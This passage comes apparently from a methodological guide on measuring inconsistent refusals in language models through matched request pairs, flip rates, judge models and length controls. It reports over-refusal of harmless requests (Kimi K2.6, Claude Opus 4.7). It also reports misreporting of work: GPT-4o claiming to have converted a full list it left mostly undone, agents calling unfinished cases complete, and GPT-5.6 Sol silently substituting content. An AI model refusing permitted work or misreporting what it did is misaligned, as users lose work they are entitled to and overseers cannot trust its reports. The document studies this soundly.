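Raw agreement between raters flatters them when most pairs match, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

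κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 pairs, and each calls 85 of the pairs equivalent. They would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance (0.85² + 0.15²), so κ is about 0.61, which is decent but much less impressive than 90% agreement.

Two human raters using the nine-feature codebook had an average agreement of 0.83. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a request asked for an action or a judgement (0.98), but less well on whether it claimed to do no harm (0.68) and whether it stated the hidden facts (0.75). The weaker agreement on hidden facts is a problem because stating them strongly affects refusals.

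When raters disagree, the evaluator should first find out why. If one of them noticed a stray detail, the evaluator can fix the wording and show the pair to new raters. If they disagree about whether the aim is the same, it's better to take the pair out of the main analysis and report the results with and without such pairs. Röttger and colleagues settled disagreements about models' replies by discussion among the annotators. That works well for labelling replies but is riskier for judging equivalence, because raters can talk each other into agreeing about a request that really is ambiguous, and the model receives the request without their discussion.

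These checks discard a lot of material. Meguimtsop and Acuna started with 200 requests. The rewriting model's guardrails blocked 40 of them, and only 116 of the remaining 160 rewrites changed the intended feature while leaving the other important ones alone. The requests that a model won't rewrite are probably among the more alarming ones, so a person should rewrite those by hand. A model checked the rewrites in this study, so the 116 that passed still haven't had the human check described here.

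### What the older test sets could detect

XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as asking how to kill a person. This design is good at catching models that refuse because of individual words. Llama 2 with its original safety prompt refused 38% of the safe requests outright and another 21.6% in part, and Röttger and colleagues concluded that the model was oversensitive to particular words and phrases.

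Every XSTest request is a single English question, so the set can't show whether a model treats an essay differently from its outline. Its pairs also keep the form and change the aim, while a matched set needs the same aim in different forms. RefusalBench likewise keeps the wording and varies the risk. XSTest also has little left to detect, since the current models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe requests.

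In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the search for over-refusals. One model wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each into five that should be safe but still sound alarming. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

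OR-Bench can therefore measure how cautious a model is overall, but not whether it is consistent. The rewriting deliberately changes what the user wants, and the five rewrites need not share an aim. Refusal rates on the hard subset are high because Cui and colleagues filled it with requests that several leading models had already refused. They also called refusal "a false binary", since partial answers are possible.

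Of the three, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to changing only a request's form. It has 440 unsafe requests written as commands, each reworded in 20 ways, including as a question, in slang, with technical terms, in other languages and in code. The rewording is meant to keep the aim of each request the same. When the commands were turned into questions, three of eight models complied 8 to 13 points less often, and the other five changed by no more than 2 points in either direction. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points.

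Some of those rewordings change more than wording. Persuasive versions add reasons and claims of authority that the original didn't contain. The model often couldn't handle encoded versions and replied with nonsense, which was scored as a refusal. Turning a command into a question can also change the requested output. In the example that Xie and colleagues use to introduce the question form, a command to write a tutorial becomes a question asking the model to teach the user. None of the rewordings is meant to change the requested output, and the set has no pairs in which one request asks for a whole text and the other for its outline.

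### Newer sets that pair forms of one request

SciIntBench, published in May 2026, is much closer to what an evaluator needs. Each scenario has four dishonest versions, from most overt to most covert, and a harmless one. Three annotators confirmed that the harmless versions were harmless, with an agreement of 0.894 on a statistic similar to kappa. The average refusal rate across 16 models fell from 79.4% for the most overt version to 55.5%, 45.4% and 28.3% for the increasingly covert ones.

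Meguimtsop and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to framing, but the task also changes. The most overt requests often ask whether a plan is acceptable, while the next version asks the model to carry it out. That change alone can move the measured refusal rate by 36 points, so it is unclear how much of the first drop, from 79.4% to 55.5%, comes from the misconduct being less obvious. The comparison between 55.5% and 28.3% is more reliable because both versions ask for practical help with the same misconduct.

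The follow-up by Meguimtsop and Acuna fixes this by changing one feature at a time, while *Door-in-the-Face Requests* rewrites 265 refused requests as requests for explanations. Neither study tests requests for a full text, an outline, a template and a critique that all serve the same aim. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's refusals depend on how complete the requested text is will have to write most of the requests from scratch, though the scenarios in SciIntBench are a good starting point.

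## Running, grading and scoring the tests

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request in one run and answer the identical request in the next. An evaluator who sends each form of a request once will find some differences even if form has no effect.

If a model refuses a request with probability p, the chance that two runs give one refusal and one answer is

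2p(1 − p)

because the refusal can come in either run. The chance is 18% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5. These chance differences inflate the *flip rate*, which is the share of matched pairs in which the model refuses one form and answers the other. To find out how much of the flip rate comes from form, the evaluator has to run each form several times and measure how often it disagrees with itself.

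It's best to calculate this self-disagreement for each request and then average the results, because the overall refusal rate can be misleading. A model that always refuses half of the requests and never refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 50%, but its answers never change from run to run. If the model refuses a request in k of n runs, the share of run pairs that disagree is 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)). For example, if it refuses in two of five runs, 60% of the pairs disagree.

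For two forms that the model refuses with probabilities p and q, a little algebra gives

flip rate between forms = average self-disagreement of the two forms + (p − q)²

Suppose the model refuses the full text 90% of the time and the outline 30% of the time. Two runs of the same form will differ in 18% of pairs for the full text and 42% for the outline, an average of 30%. A run of one form and a run of the other will differ in 66% of pairs. The extra 36 percentage points are the square of the real difference in refusal rates, 0.6.

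The flip rate is poor at detecting small effects because it depends on the square of the difference in refusal rates, so a 10-point difference adds only one point to it. The *form gap* is the refusal rate for one form minus the rate for the other, averaged over matched sets. It detects small effects better because chance differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

### How much refusals vary between runs

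Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured this variation on seven fairly small open models. They first had each model always choose the most probable next word and noted which requests it refused. Then they ran every request ten times at a temperature of 2.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

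A temperature of 2.0 is far more random than ordinary use, so these figures don't say how often a typical chatbot changes its answer. They do suggest that the variation is concentrated in a minority of requests. On average, a single run kept about 92% of the refusals. If every request had had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal, about 57% of them would have lost it at least once in ten runs, which is well above what any of the models showed. (Some of the lost refusals may have been incoherent text, so the comparison is rough.)

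Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the variation, but the evaluator would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use. Evaluators also often can't change the setting. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) couldn't change the temperature of three of the models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

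Five runs per request is a reasonable number. Some evaluators take the majority verdict, which works well for requests that the model nearly always answers or nearly always refuses. If the model refuses 10% of the time, taking the majority cuts the chance that two verdicts differ at random from 18% to under 2%, but if it refuses half the time, the chance stays at 50%. Evaluators care most about borderline requests, so it's better to keep the proportion of refusals for each request than a single verdict.

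Extra runs also provide no information about requests outside the test. After about five runs, the money is probably better spent on new matched sets.

### Keeping the conditions equal

The evaluator should send each request in a new conversation, with the same standing instructions, and mix the forms in random order. If all the full-text requests ran before all the outline requests, a change in the service could look like an effect of form.

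A model's refusals can change without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues, and reran the test every two weeks. GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. An evaluator who tested one form of a request in July and another in September could have mistaken either change for a difference between the forms.

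Standing instructions can matter even more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent biology research requests to five models under several standing instructions. Amazon Nova Pro refused under 1% of the requests with a neutral instruction and 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally refused 41.7% of the harmless requests, but refused 61.7% when the instruction identified the user as a credentialed researcher. The Claude result rests on only twelve requests, and the confidence intervals overlap, although Weidener and colleagues say they don't. Still, it fits the earlier finding from cybersecurity that claiming authorisation can make refusal more likely.

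For every run, the evaluator should save the full reply, the date, the exact model version, the settings, the access route and any stop code. A saved reply is easy to regrade, but a run can be impossible to repeat once the company has changed the model.

### Grading what the reply delivers

A yes-or-no label hides most of what an evaluator of inconsistent refusals wants to know. Four grades are enough to describe how much of the request the model fulfilled. Here they are for the psychologist who wants a complete methods section that hides the removal of 18 participants:

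| Grade | What the reply contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing the user could use | A short refusal |
| Substitute | Something useful but different | A section that reports the 18 removals |
| Partial | A recognisable part of what the user asked for | Notes for a section that omits the removals |
| Full | Everything the user asked for | A finished section that omits the removals |

An offer of help doesn't count as a substitute until the model carries it out. Li and colleagues counted offers and substitutes separately, and found that 55% of non-compliant replies offered an alternative, well above the share that provided one.

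The reply also needs a label for whether it contains the restricted substance, which here is anything that helps to conceal the removal. The grade doesn't determine this label. A model might decline to write the section but explain how to describe the sample so that no reviewer notices the removal, which is a substitute that contains the restricted substance. Another might write only the paragraphs on equipment and procedure, which is a partial answer without it.

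The separate label matters because the grades depend on the request. An outline is a full answer to a request for an outline but a partial answer to a request for the finished text. To check whether the model gave away the same content in both forms, an evaluator has to compare the restricted-substance labels rather than the grades.

To calculate refusal rates, the evaluator reduces the four grades to two. The simplest rule counts "none" and "substitute" as refusals, and "partial" and "full" as answers. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, because it can change the form gap. A model can give part of an essay more easily than part of an outline, so partial answers will probably be more common for full texts, and counting them as refusals would widen the gap. Reporting the gap under both rules shows how much it depends on the choice.

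### Refusals that look like answers

Some models replace the requested content without saying that they are declining. The clearest evidence comes from the persuasion study by Dementaviciute and colleagues (October 2026), which ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models. In one test, the model received a factual question and a false answer, and had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. The test combined 120 questions with eleven persuasion strategies, for a total of 1,320 paragraphs per model.

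GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Software that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have recorded a refusal rate near zero.

The models declined to argue for the false claim in between 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1, from LG) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of the paragraphs, counting both open refusals and silent corrections. Models that declined more often seemed less persuasive (rank correlation −0.81). When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The low scores of models that often declined therefore reflected their willingness more than their ability.

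The 64% is less certain than it looks because a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the labelling. Still, the model would have to be very inaccurate to produce 64% if the true rate were near zero.

An evaluator should decide what a silent substitute would look like in each form before grading. This is easy in the false-claim test, where a paragraph either supports the claim or doesn't. Dementaviciute and colleagues couldn't detect indirect refusals consistently in the other eight tests, because the refusals looked different in each one. A test of form has the same difficulty, since a substituted essay might argue the opposite case at length, while a substituted outline might differ from the requested one by a single line.

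The model may have been right to make the substitution, since a policy might well forbid writing misleading evidence, but making it silently may still be a fault under the developers' rules on openness. So it's worth recording next to the grade whether the model disclosed that it was declining.

### Choosing and checking a judge model

A test with 100 matched pairs and five runs of each request produces 1,000 replies, which is more than most evaluators want to read. A judge model can grade them, but it should come from a different developer than the models under test, because a judge may be lenient towards replies that resemble its own. A panel of judges is safer than a single one. Weidener and colleagues used three judges, from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, and took the majority label.

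Judges can fail badly without anyone noticing. When Weidener and colleagues tested standing instructions, they had to replace two of their usual judges, which were unavailable. One replacement, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, labelled 58% of the replies "non-responsive", but a manual check showed that the affected replies had real content, including long technical answers. When that label was counted as refusal, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of requests with no standing instruction and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt. With the label excluded, the figures were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction now appeared to increase refusals instead of reducing them. The panel's rule for three-way ties probably made the problem worse, because it chose the most restrictive label.

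The same rule undermines a conclusion about how the judges disagreed in the main test. The three judges each gave a different label to 257 of 12,684 replies. Weidener and colleagues report that the final label was some kind of refusal or non-response in all but one of these cases, and conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. But only two of the five labels count as compliance, so three different labels must include at least one from the restrictive end, and the tie rule always picks one of those. The final labels would look the same even if the judges had disagreed completely about whether the model had helped. This affects only 2% of replies, so it can't have changed the main results much.

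People should check a sample of the judge's labels. In the study by Li and colleagues, two people graded 100 replies as full, partial or non-compliant and agreed on every one. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched these labels about as well as the main judge, GPT-5.5, did. GPT-5.5 was weakest at recognising substitutes, with a kappa of 0.605 against 0.780 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both judges came from companies whose models were in the test, so it helps that they agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people.

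For a test of form, the sample should include plenty of replies to each form, because an error that affects one form more than another creates a gap where none exists. Suppose the model refuses half of the requests in both forms. If the judge misses 2% of the refusals of full texts and 10% of the refusals of outlines, the measured rates will be 49% and 45%, a false gap of 4 points, even though the judge's overall accuracy looks excellent. The sample should also include extra partial answers and substitutes, since most errors will be there.

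Matching stock phrases is a cheaper way to detect refusals, and it works for blunt ones. On a sample of 150 requests, Weidener and colleagues found that it agreed with their judges 97.3% of the time on whether the model had refused. All four misses were hedged refusals, which a test of partial answers needs to catch.

Classifier blocks should be counted separately, because a judge can't tell from an empty reply what the model would have written. Li and colleagues separated out these blocks, which made up 2% of replies, and another 0.5% that the judge refused to grade. A person should grade the replies that the judge refuses. Timeouts and replies that break off early aren't refusals either, and need to be rerun.

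The evaluator can then calculate the form gap twice. If blocks count as refusals, the gap measures what users experience. If every pair with a block is left out, it measures the model's own decisions, but only on requests that the filter lets through.

### What RefusalBench found

RefusalBench is one of the most thorough recent tests of refusal. It shows how much repeated runs and detailed grades add, and how much they can leave unclear. Its requests vary in risk rather than form. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent 141 requests to 19 models, five times each, and graded 13,389 replies. The requests come in 47 triples, each setting one task in computational protein design for three targets: a harmless human protein, a "borderline" protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" protein from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins.

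Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Since a high rate could mean either good judgement or indiscriminate caution, the study also used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often, however high the rate. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dual-use ones. The last column below replaces the dual-use requests with 15 requests that any model should refuse, because they state a harmful goal and have no defensive or medical purpose.

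| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J | J with clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
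| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, including the harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of dual-use requests, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 33.3% in that version to 76.6% in Opus 4.7.

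Gemini's two scores show how much J depends on which refusals count as correct. The ordinary dual-use requests describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, and a policy could reasonably permit them. Under such a policy, Gemini would be right to refuse few of them, and Grok's refusals would be errors. Weidener and colleagues didn't have experts judge which refusals were warranted, so J measures how strongly a model responds to risk, but not whether it refuses the right requests.

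The five grades in RefusalBench also showed partial help, which the refusal rates missed. Gemini refused 17.0% of the dual-use requests, but in another 64.3% it helped with part of the task and hedged or left something out. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them and gave partial help in 36.2%. Nine of the 18 frontier models (the count excludes Llama) refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial help in at least a tenth. A yes-or-no label would record most of these partial replies as plain compliance.

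Only about a third of the nine models' 540 partial replies gave a safety reason, so it isn't clear how many were safety decisions. The rest may have hedged because the model was unsure of the science. The study also didn't examine what the partial replies contained. Weidener and colleagues say they could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection to harmless information. A label for whether a reply held back substantive content would have distinguished these cases.

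Some of the results come close to testing whether a request's form affects refusals. With harmless human proteins, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline proteins, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts and every request of the other seven types. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight types of request beforehand by how directly someone could use the output, and refusals of harmless requests broadly followed that ranking. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.976, but their published rates give about 0.88. The tasks have different aims, so these differences aren't form gaps, but they suggest that the type of deliverable can affect refusals even when the target is harmless.

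#### Refusals by the access path

After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's services as for other companies'. The test included only four Anthropic models, so the plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to the access path, which includes the model and any filters and instructions around it.

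They support this reading by noting that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study automatically assigned that reason to filtered replies without showing them to a judge. The share of refusals that were filter blocks is more convincing. On the 15 clearly harmful requests, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a filter block, as were the vast majority of their refusals in the test of standing instructions.

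RefusalBench counts filter blocks as direct refusals, so its main figures can't show whether Opus 4.7 became more cautious than Opus 4.6 or whether Anthropic put a stricter filter in front of it. The difference may not matter to a researcher who can't get an answer, but a developer needs to know it to fix the problem.

#### Other limits of the study

The triples don't hold the wording completely fixed. In the example Weidener and colleagues print, the harmless request asks the model to specify a protocol, and the dual-use one asks it to outline a methodology. This difference in form could make the dual-use request look milder than the harmless one. The paper also defines "strict refusal" in three different ways. The rates in the table above count both direct refusals and replies that deflected or changed the task.

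All the requests concern one field, and the main test used one temperature and one standing instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the rates are best read as results from May 2026.

### Calculating the form gap and the flip rate

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an evaluator has 100 matched pairs, each pairing a request for a full text with a request for its outline, and grades one run of each request.

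| | Outline answered | Outline refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text answered | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Full text refused | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The model refused 56% of the full texts and 34% of the outlines, so the form gap is 22 points. It gave different answers in 26 + 4 = 30 pairs, so the flip rate is 30%.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap this large could easily be chance. It uses only the 30 pairs that flipped, since the other 70 carry no information about which form the model refuses more. If form made no difference, random variation would produce flips in both directions equally often, giving about 15 of each. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

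(|26 − 4| − 1)² / (26 + 4) = 441 / 30 = 14.7

The 1 is a standard correction for small counts, and without it the result would be 16.1. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and a result of 14.7 or more only about once in 8,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the form gap runs from about 12 to 32 points, so the effect is real but its size is rather uncertain.

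The flip rate should be compared with how often the model's decision changes when the same prompt is run again. Suppose this happens 12% of the time for the full texts and 10% for the outlines. Subtracting the 11% average from the 30% flip rate leaves 19 points that form can explain. If every pair had the same 22-point difference in refusal probability, form would add only about 5 points (0.22²). The effect must therefore be large in some pairs and small or absent in others. The evaluator should look at what the strongly affected pairs have in common.

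If the evaluator had relied on stock phrases to detect refusals, it could have missed much of this gap by counting silent substitutions as answers. For example, if the model had quietly written something else instead of refusing 8 of the 26 full texts, those pairs would have moved to the "answered" row, and the measured gap would have fallen from 22 points to 14.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 100 pairs are really 25 aims with four paraphrases each, or 20 pairs with five runs each, the test will overstate the evidence. In RefusalBench, which ran each request five times, Claude Opus 4.7 refused where Opus 4.6 had answered in 112 cases, and the reverse happened once. When Weidener and colleagues took the majority verdict on each request, the counts fell to 23 and zero. That difference is still very unlikely to be chance, but a smaller effect might no longer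 have been significant. A simple remedy is to resample whole aims, with all their paraphrases and runs, when calculating confidence intervals.

### Sorting the pairs that flipped

The policy may require some of the form gap, so the evaluator still has to use the restricted-substance labels to decide whether the two answers in each flipped pair ought to differ. It's worth running each flipped pair several more times before sorting them, because the self-disagreement above suggests that perhaps a third of the 30 flips are chance.

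For simplicity, suppose all 26 pairs in which the model refused only the full text hold up, and that two people who know the policy sort them like this:

| Verdict | Pairs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 9 | The policy permits the full text, so the model should have written it |
| Leak | 10 | The policy forbids the full text, and the outline contains the restricted substance |
| Justified difference | 7 | Nothing, because the outline leaves the restricted substance out |

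The model made a mistake in 19 of the 26 pairs, but no single change would correct them all. Making it refuse all 26 outlines would stop the 10 leaks but create 16 over-refusals. Making it write all 26 full texts would correct the 9 over-refusals but create 17 policy violations. Either change would remove all 26 flips and make the model look far more consistent.

These shares are also less precise than the form gap because they rest on only 26 pairs. Leaks make up 38% of the pairs, but the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 57%. To tell whether a model mainly leaks or over-refuses, an evaluator will need several hundred pairs.

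The 4 pairs that flipped the other way need the same sorting, and so do at least a sample of the 70 that didn't flip. The model may have wrongly refused both forms in some of the 30 pairs, or wrongly answered both in some of the 40, and neither the form gap nor the flip rate would show these errors.

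## Ruling out length and effort as the reason

A model that refuses to write a full text but supplies an outline may be avoiding a long answer rather than a harmful one. Before concluding that the content caused the refusal, an evaluator should check whether the model also refuses to write harmless texts of the same length.

In *The refusal problem in large language models*, Sean Goedecke describes asking GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in mid-2025 to print the French name of every whole number up to 1,000, with its letter count. The model said this was too much output, or gave only a sample. It would do ten or twenty numbers at a time, and would eventually finish the list if the user kept telling it to continue. It would also write a script to produce the whole list at once. The request was harmless, yet the model withheld the full list while providing part of it or a way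 to generate it.

Goedecke suggests a few causes. The training data may contain little long, repetitive output, human raters may have given such output low scores during post-training, or the model may be imitating a person, who would also refuse to count to a thousand. These are guesses, and he gives no refusal rates.

Sometimes the model stops partway without reporting it. In *4o just can't do a complete list*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked GPT-4o to convert 149 lines of web addresses. It converted about 20, added a comment that the pattern continued, and reported that it had converted them all.

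### How often models refuse harmless work for its length

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 harmless tasks, such as expanding a short story or answering an open question, and asked for ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, for the Chinese half). Each model could write up to 65,536 tokens, or its maximum if that was lower. Refusals over length were negligible up to 1,024 words and stayed under 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words they averaged more than 10%, and for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini they came close to 50%.

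o3-mini mostly declined outright, while o1-mini mostly declined and then wrote something shorter. In one of the Chinese examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a word limit and offered a detailed framework with the main arguments in place of the commentary the user wanted. That is the same kind of reply as the outline the student got instead of her essay, and an evaluator who saw it on a sensitive subject could easily take it for a safety decision.

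Inability doesn't explain o3-mini's refusals very well, since it was the best of the 26 models at hitting a set length. Its English texts averaged 4% over the target at 4,096 words and 80% under it at 8,192, which looks more like refusal than a gradual loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the refusals are a side effect of safety training, but they didn't test OpenAI's training, and their experiments on a base model (one without post-training) suggest that some of these refusals come from the initial training.

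The count of partial refusals is rougher than the count of outright ones. The software flagged any reply that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which a character in an 8,000-word story could easily say. It counted a reply as an outright refusal only if the reply was also under 100 words, so o3-mini's figure is probably the more reliable of the two.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

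A model that stops short may be unable to finish, may have run out of room, or may be declining. Researchers argued publicly about which of these they were seeing after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely on large puzzles. (Reasoning models write out their working before they answer.)

The best known of the four puzzles in this Apple study is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a single wrong move made the answer fail.

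Accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size, which for most models was eight or nine disks. The models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder, then less as they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues inferred from these measurements that the models have fundamental limits in reasoning.

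Goedecke thought Shojaee and colleagues had mistaken unwillingness for inability. Lawsen (2025) made a similar case with more evidence in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. He cited a replication posted on Twitter in which a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". He also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy. He gives no exact rates and says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also pointed out that the larger versions of a second puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those versions, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks.

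Lawsen's experiment suggests that a model can give the right method and still fail to print a long list. It is much weaker evidence that unwillingness caused Apple's results.

Output limits can't be the main cause. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both within the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how many tokens they could use. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it.

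Unwillingness also doesn't explain the errors well. A model that was merely unwilling to write long lists should write correct moves and then stop. With eight disks, the models Apple tested typically made a wrong move at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying out its steps. The standard solution is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it and still lose track of the disks after a few dozen moves.

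In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. But it solved solvable versions of the river puzzle with 100 pairs of people, which can take up to 200 correct moves, so a long solution alone didn't make it fail. They tested one model, with ten trials for each puzzle size.

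Occasional mistakes could explain much of the failure. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves in only about 8% of attempts, even if it is willing and knows the method. The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi therefore suggests unreliable execution more than refusal. It is harder to interpret why the model writes less reasoning near the point where its accuracy collapses. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the model implicitly recognises that the task is hopeless, but a token count can't establish that.

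The French numbers are a better example of unwillingness, because GPT-4o would produce the whole list once the user asked for it in blocks.

### Whether current models still stop early

Goedecke expected developers to solve the problem, probably by the end of 2025. Later tests have had mixed results, partly because their tasks differ.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) studied the opposite problem, replies that are far too long. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, with requests such as one for 1,200 trivia questions, and the replies often used the full 5,000-token allowance. This is evidence against a general reluctance to write long lists, but it doesn't show that the models would have finished them, since a 5,000-token reply can still be hundreds of questions short.

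The newest evidence comes from agents, models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. In *SkillHorizon* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 195 of 1,050 tasks. In one failure, it finished 11 of 81 pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. A Gemini model stopped early more often on the longest tasks. On those tasks, in 83% of its failed final answers, it had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its allowance left. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max similarly ended a research project after about a minute with a hypothesis, no experiment and the words "Ready for your next instruction."

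Current models still stop early, but much of this isn't refusal. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle simulated cases on behalf of patients, all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit of 150 actions. Agents failed to finish mainly because they couldn't find the route to a solution, and they often reported unfinished cases as complete. *MatToolBench* (2026) recorded false endings in 40–70% of the runs that agents ended themselves on tasks with graphical software, and attributes them to difficulty in telling a finished task from a pause. Early exits were the smaller problem in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where 79% of the 660 unresolved runs ended because the 90 minutes ran out while the agent was still working.

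The software around the model also affects its answers. When *SkillHorizon* reran 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the number of unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8. The long and short forms of a request therefore need to run in the same software.

None of these agent tests includes a plain request for a long harmless list, so they don't show whether Goedecke's forecast came true for the case he described.

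### A test that separates length from content

Length is an unlikely reason for refusing a one-page letter or an ordinary student essay, since refusals in *LIFEBench* were negligible up to about a thousand words. It is a much more plausible reason when the request is for a whole paper, a large program or a long dataset.

Suppose the psychologist asks for a complete 8,000-word paper that hides the removal of the 18 participants, and the model refuses. The evaluator can write three more requests. One is for an equally long paper that reports the removal. The other two are for only the 150-word paragraph about the participants. One version must still hide the removal, and the other reports it.

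| | Long: the whole paper | Short: one paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive: hides the removals** | Refused under either explanation | Refused if content is the reason |
| **Harmless: reports the removals** | Refused if length is the reason | Answered under either explanation |

If the model refuses both papers but writes both paragraphs, length is the reason. If it refuses both requests that hide the removals but writes both honest versions, content is the reason. If it refuses all four, the reason may be the general subject, or the test may be faulty.

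The model may also refuse only the long paper that hides the removals. Neither length nor concealment alone can explain that, because the model writes both an honest paper of the same length and the misleading paragraph. This result deserves the most attention because it could mean that the model treats a complete product differently from a part of one.

Real results are rarely all or nothing, so the evaluator should run each request several times and compare rates. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the long sensitive requests, 30% of the short sensitive ones, 10% of the long harmless ones and none of the short harmless ones. Length adds 50 points to refusals of the sensitive requests but only 10 to refusals of the harmless ones:

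(80 − 30) − (10 − 0) = 40 points

Those 40 points are more than the effect of length on harmless work can account for.

The refusals could still involve length, because a small influence can matter more when a request is already borderline, as with the blank image in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. To check, the evaluator can add requests for complete papers of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words, each with the same misleading paragraph. If refusals rise steadily with word count, that would point to length, while a high rate even at 1,000 words would suggest that the model is reacting to completeness.

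#### Giving the model enough room

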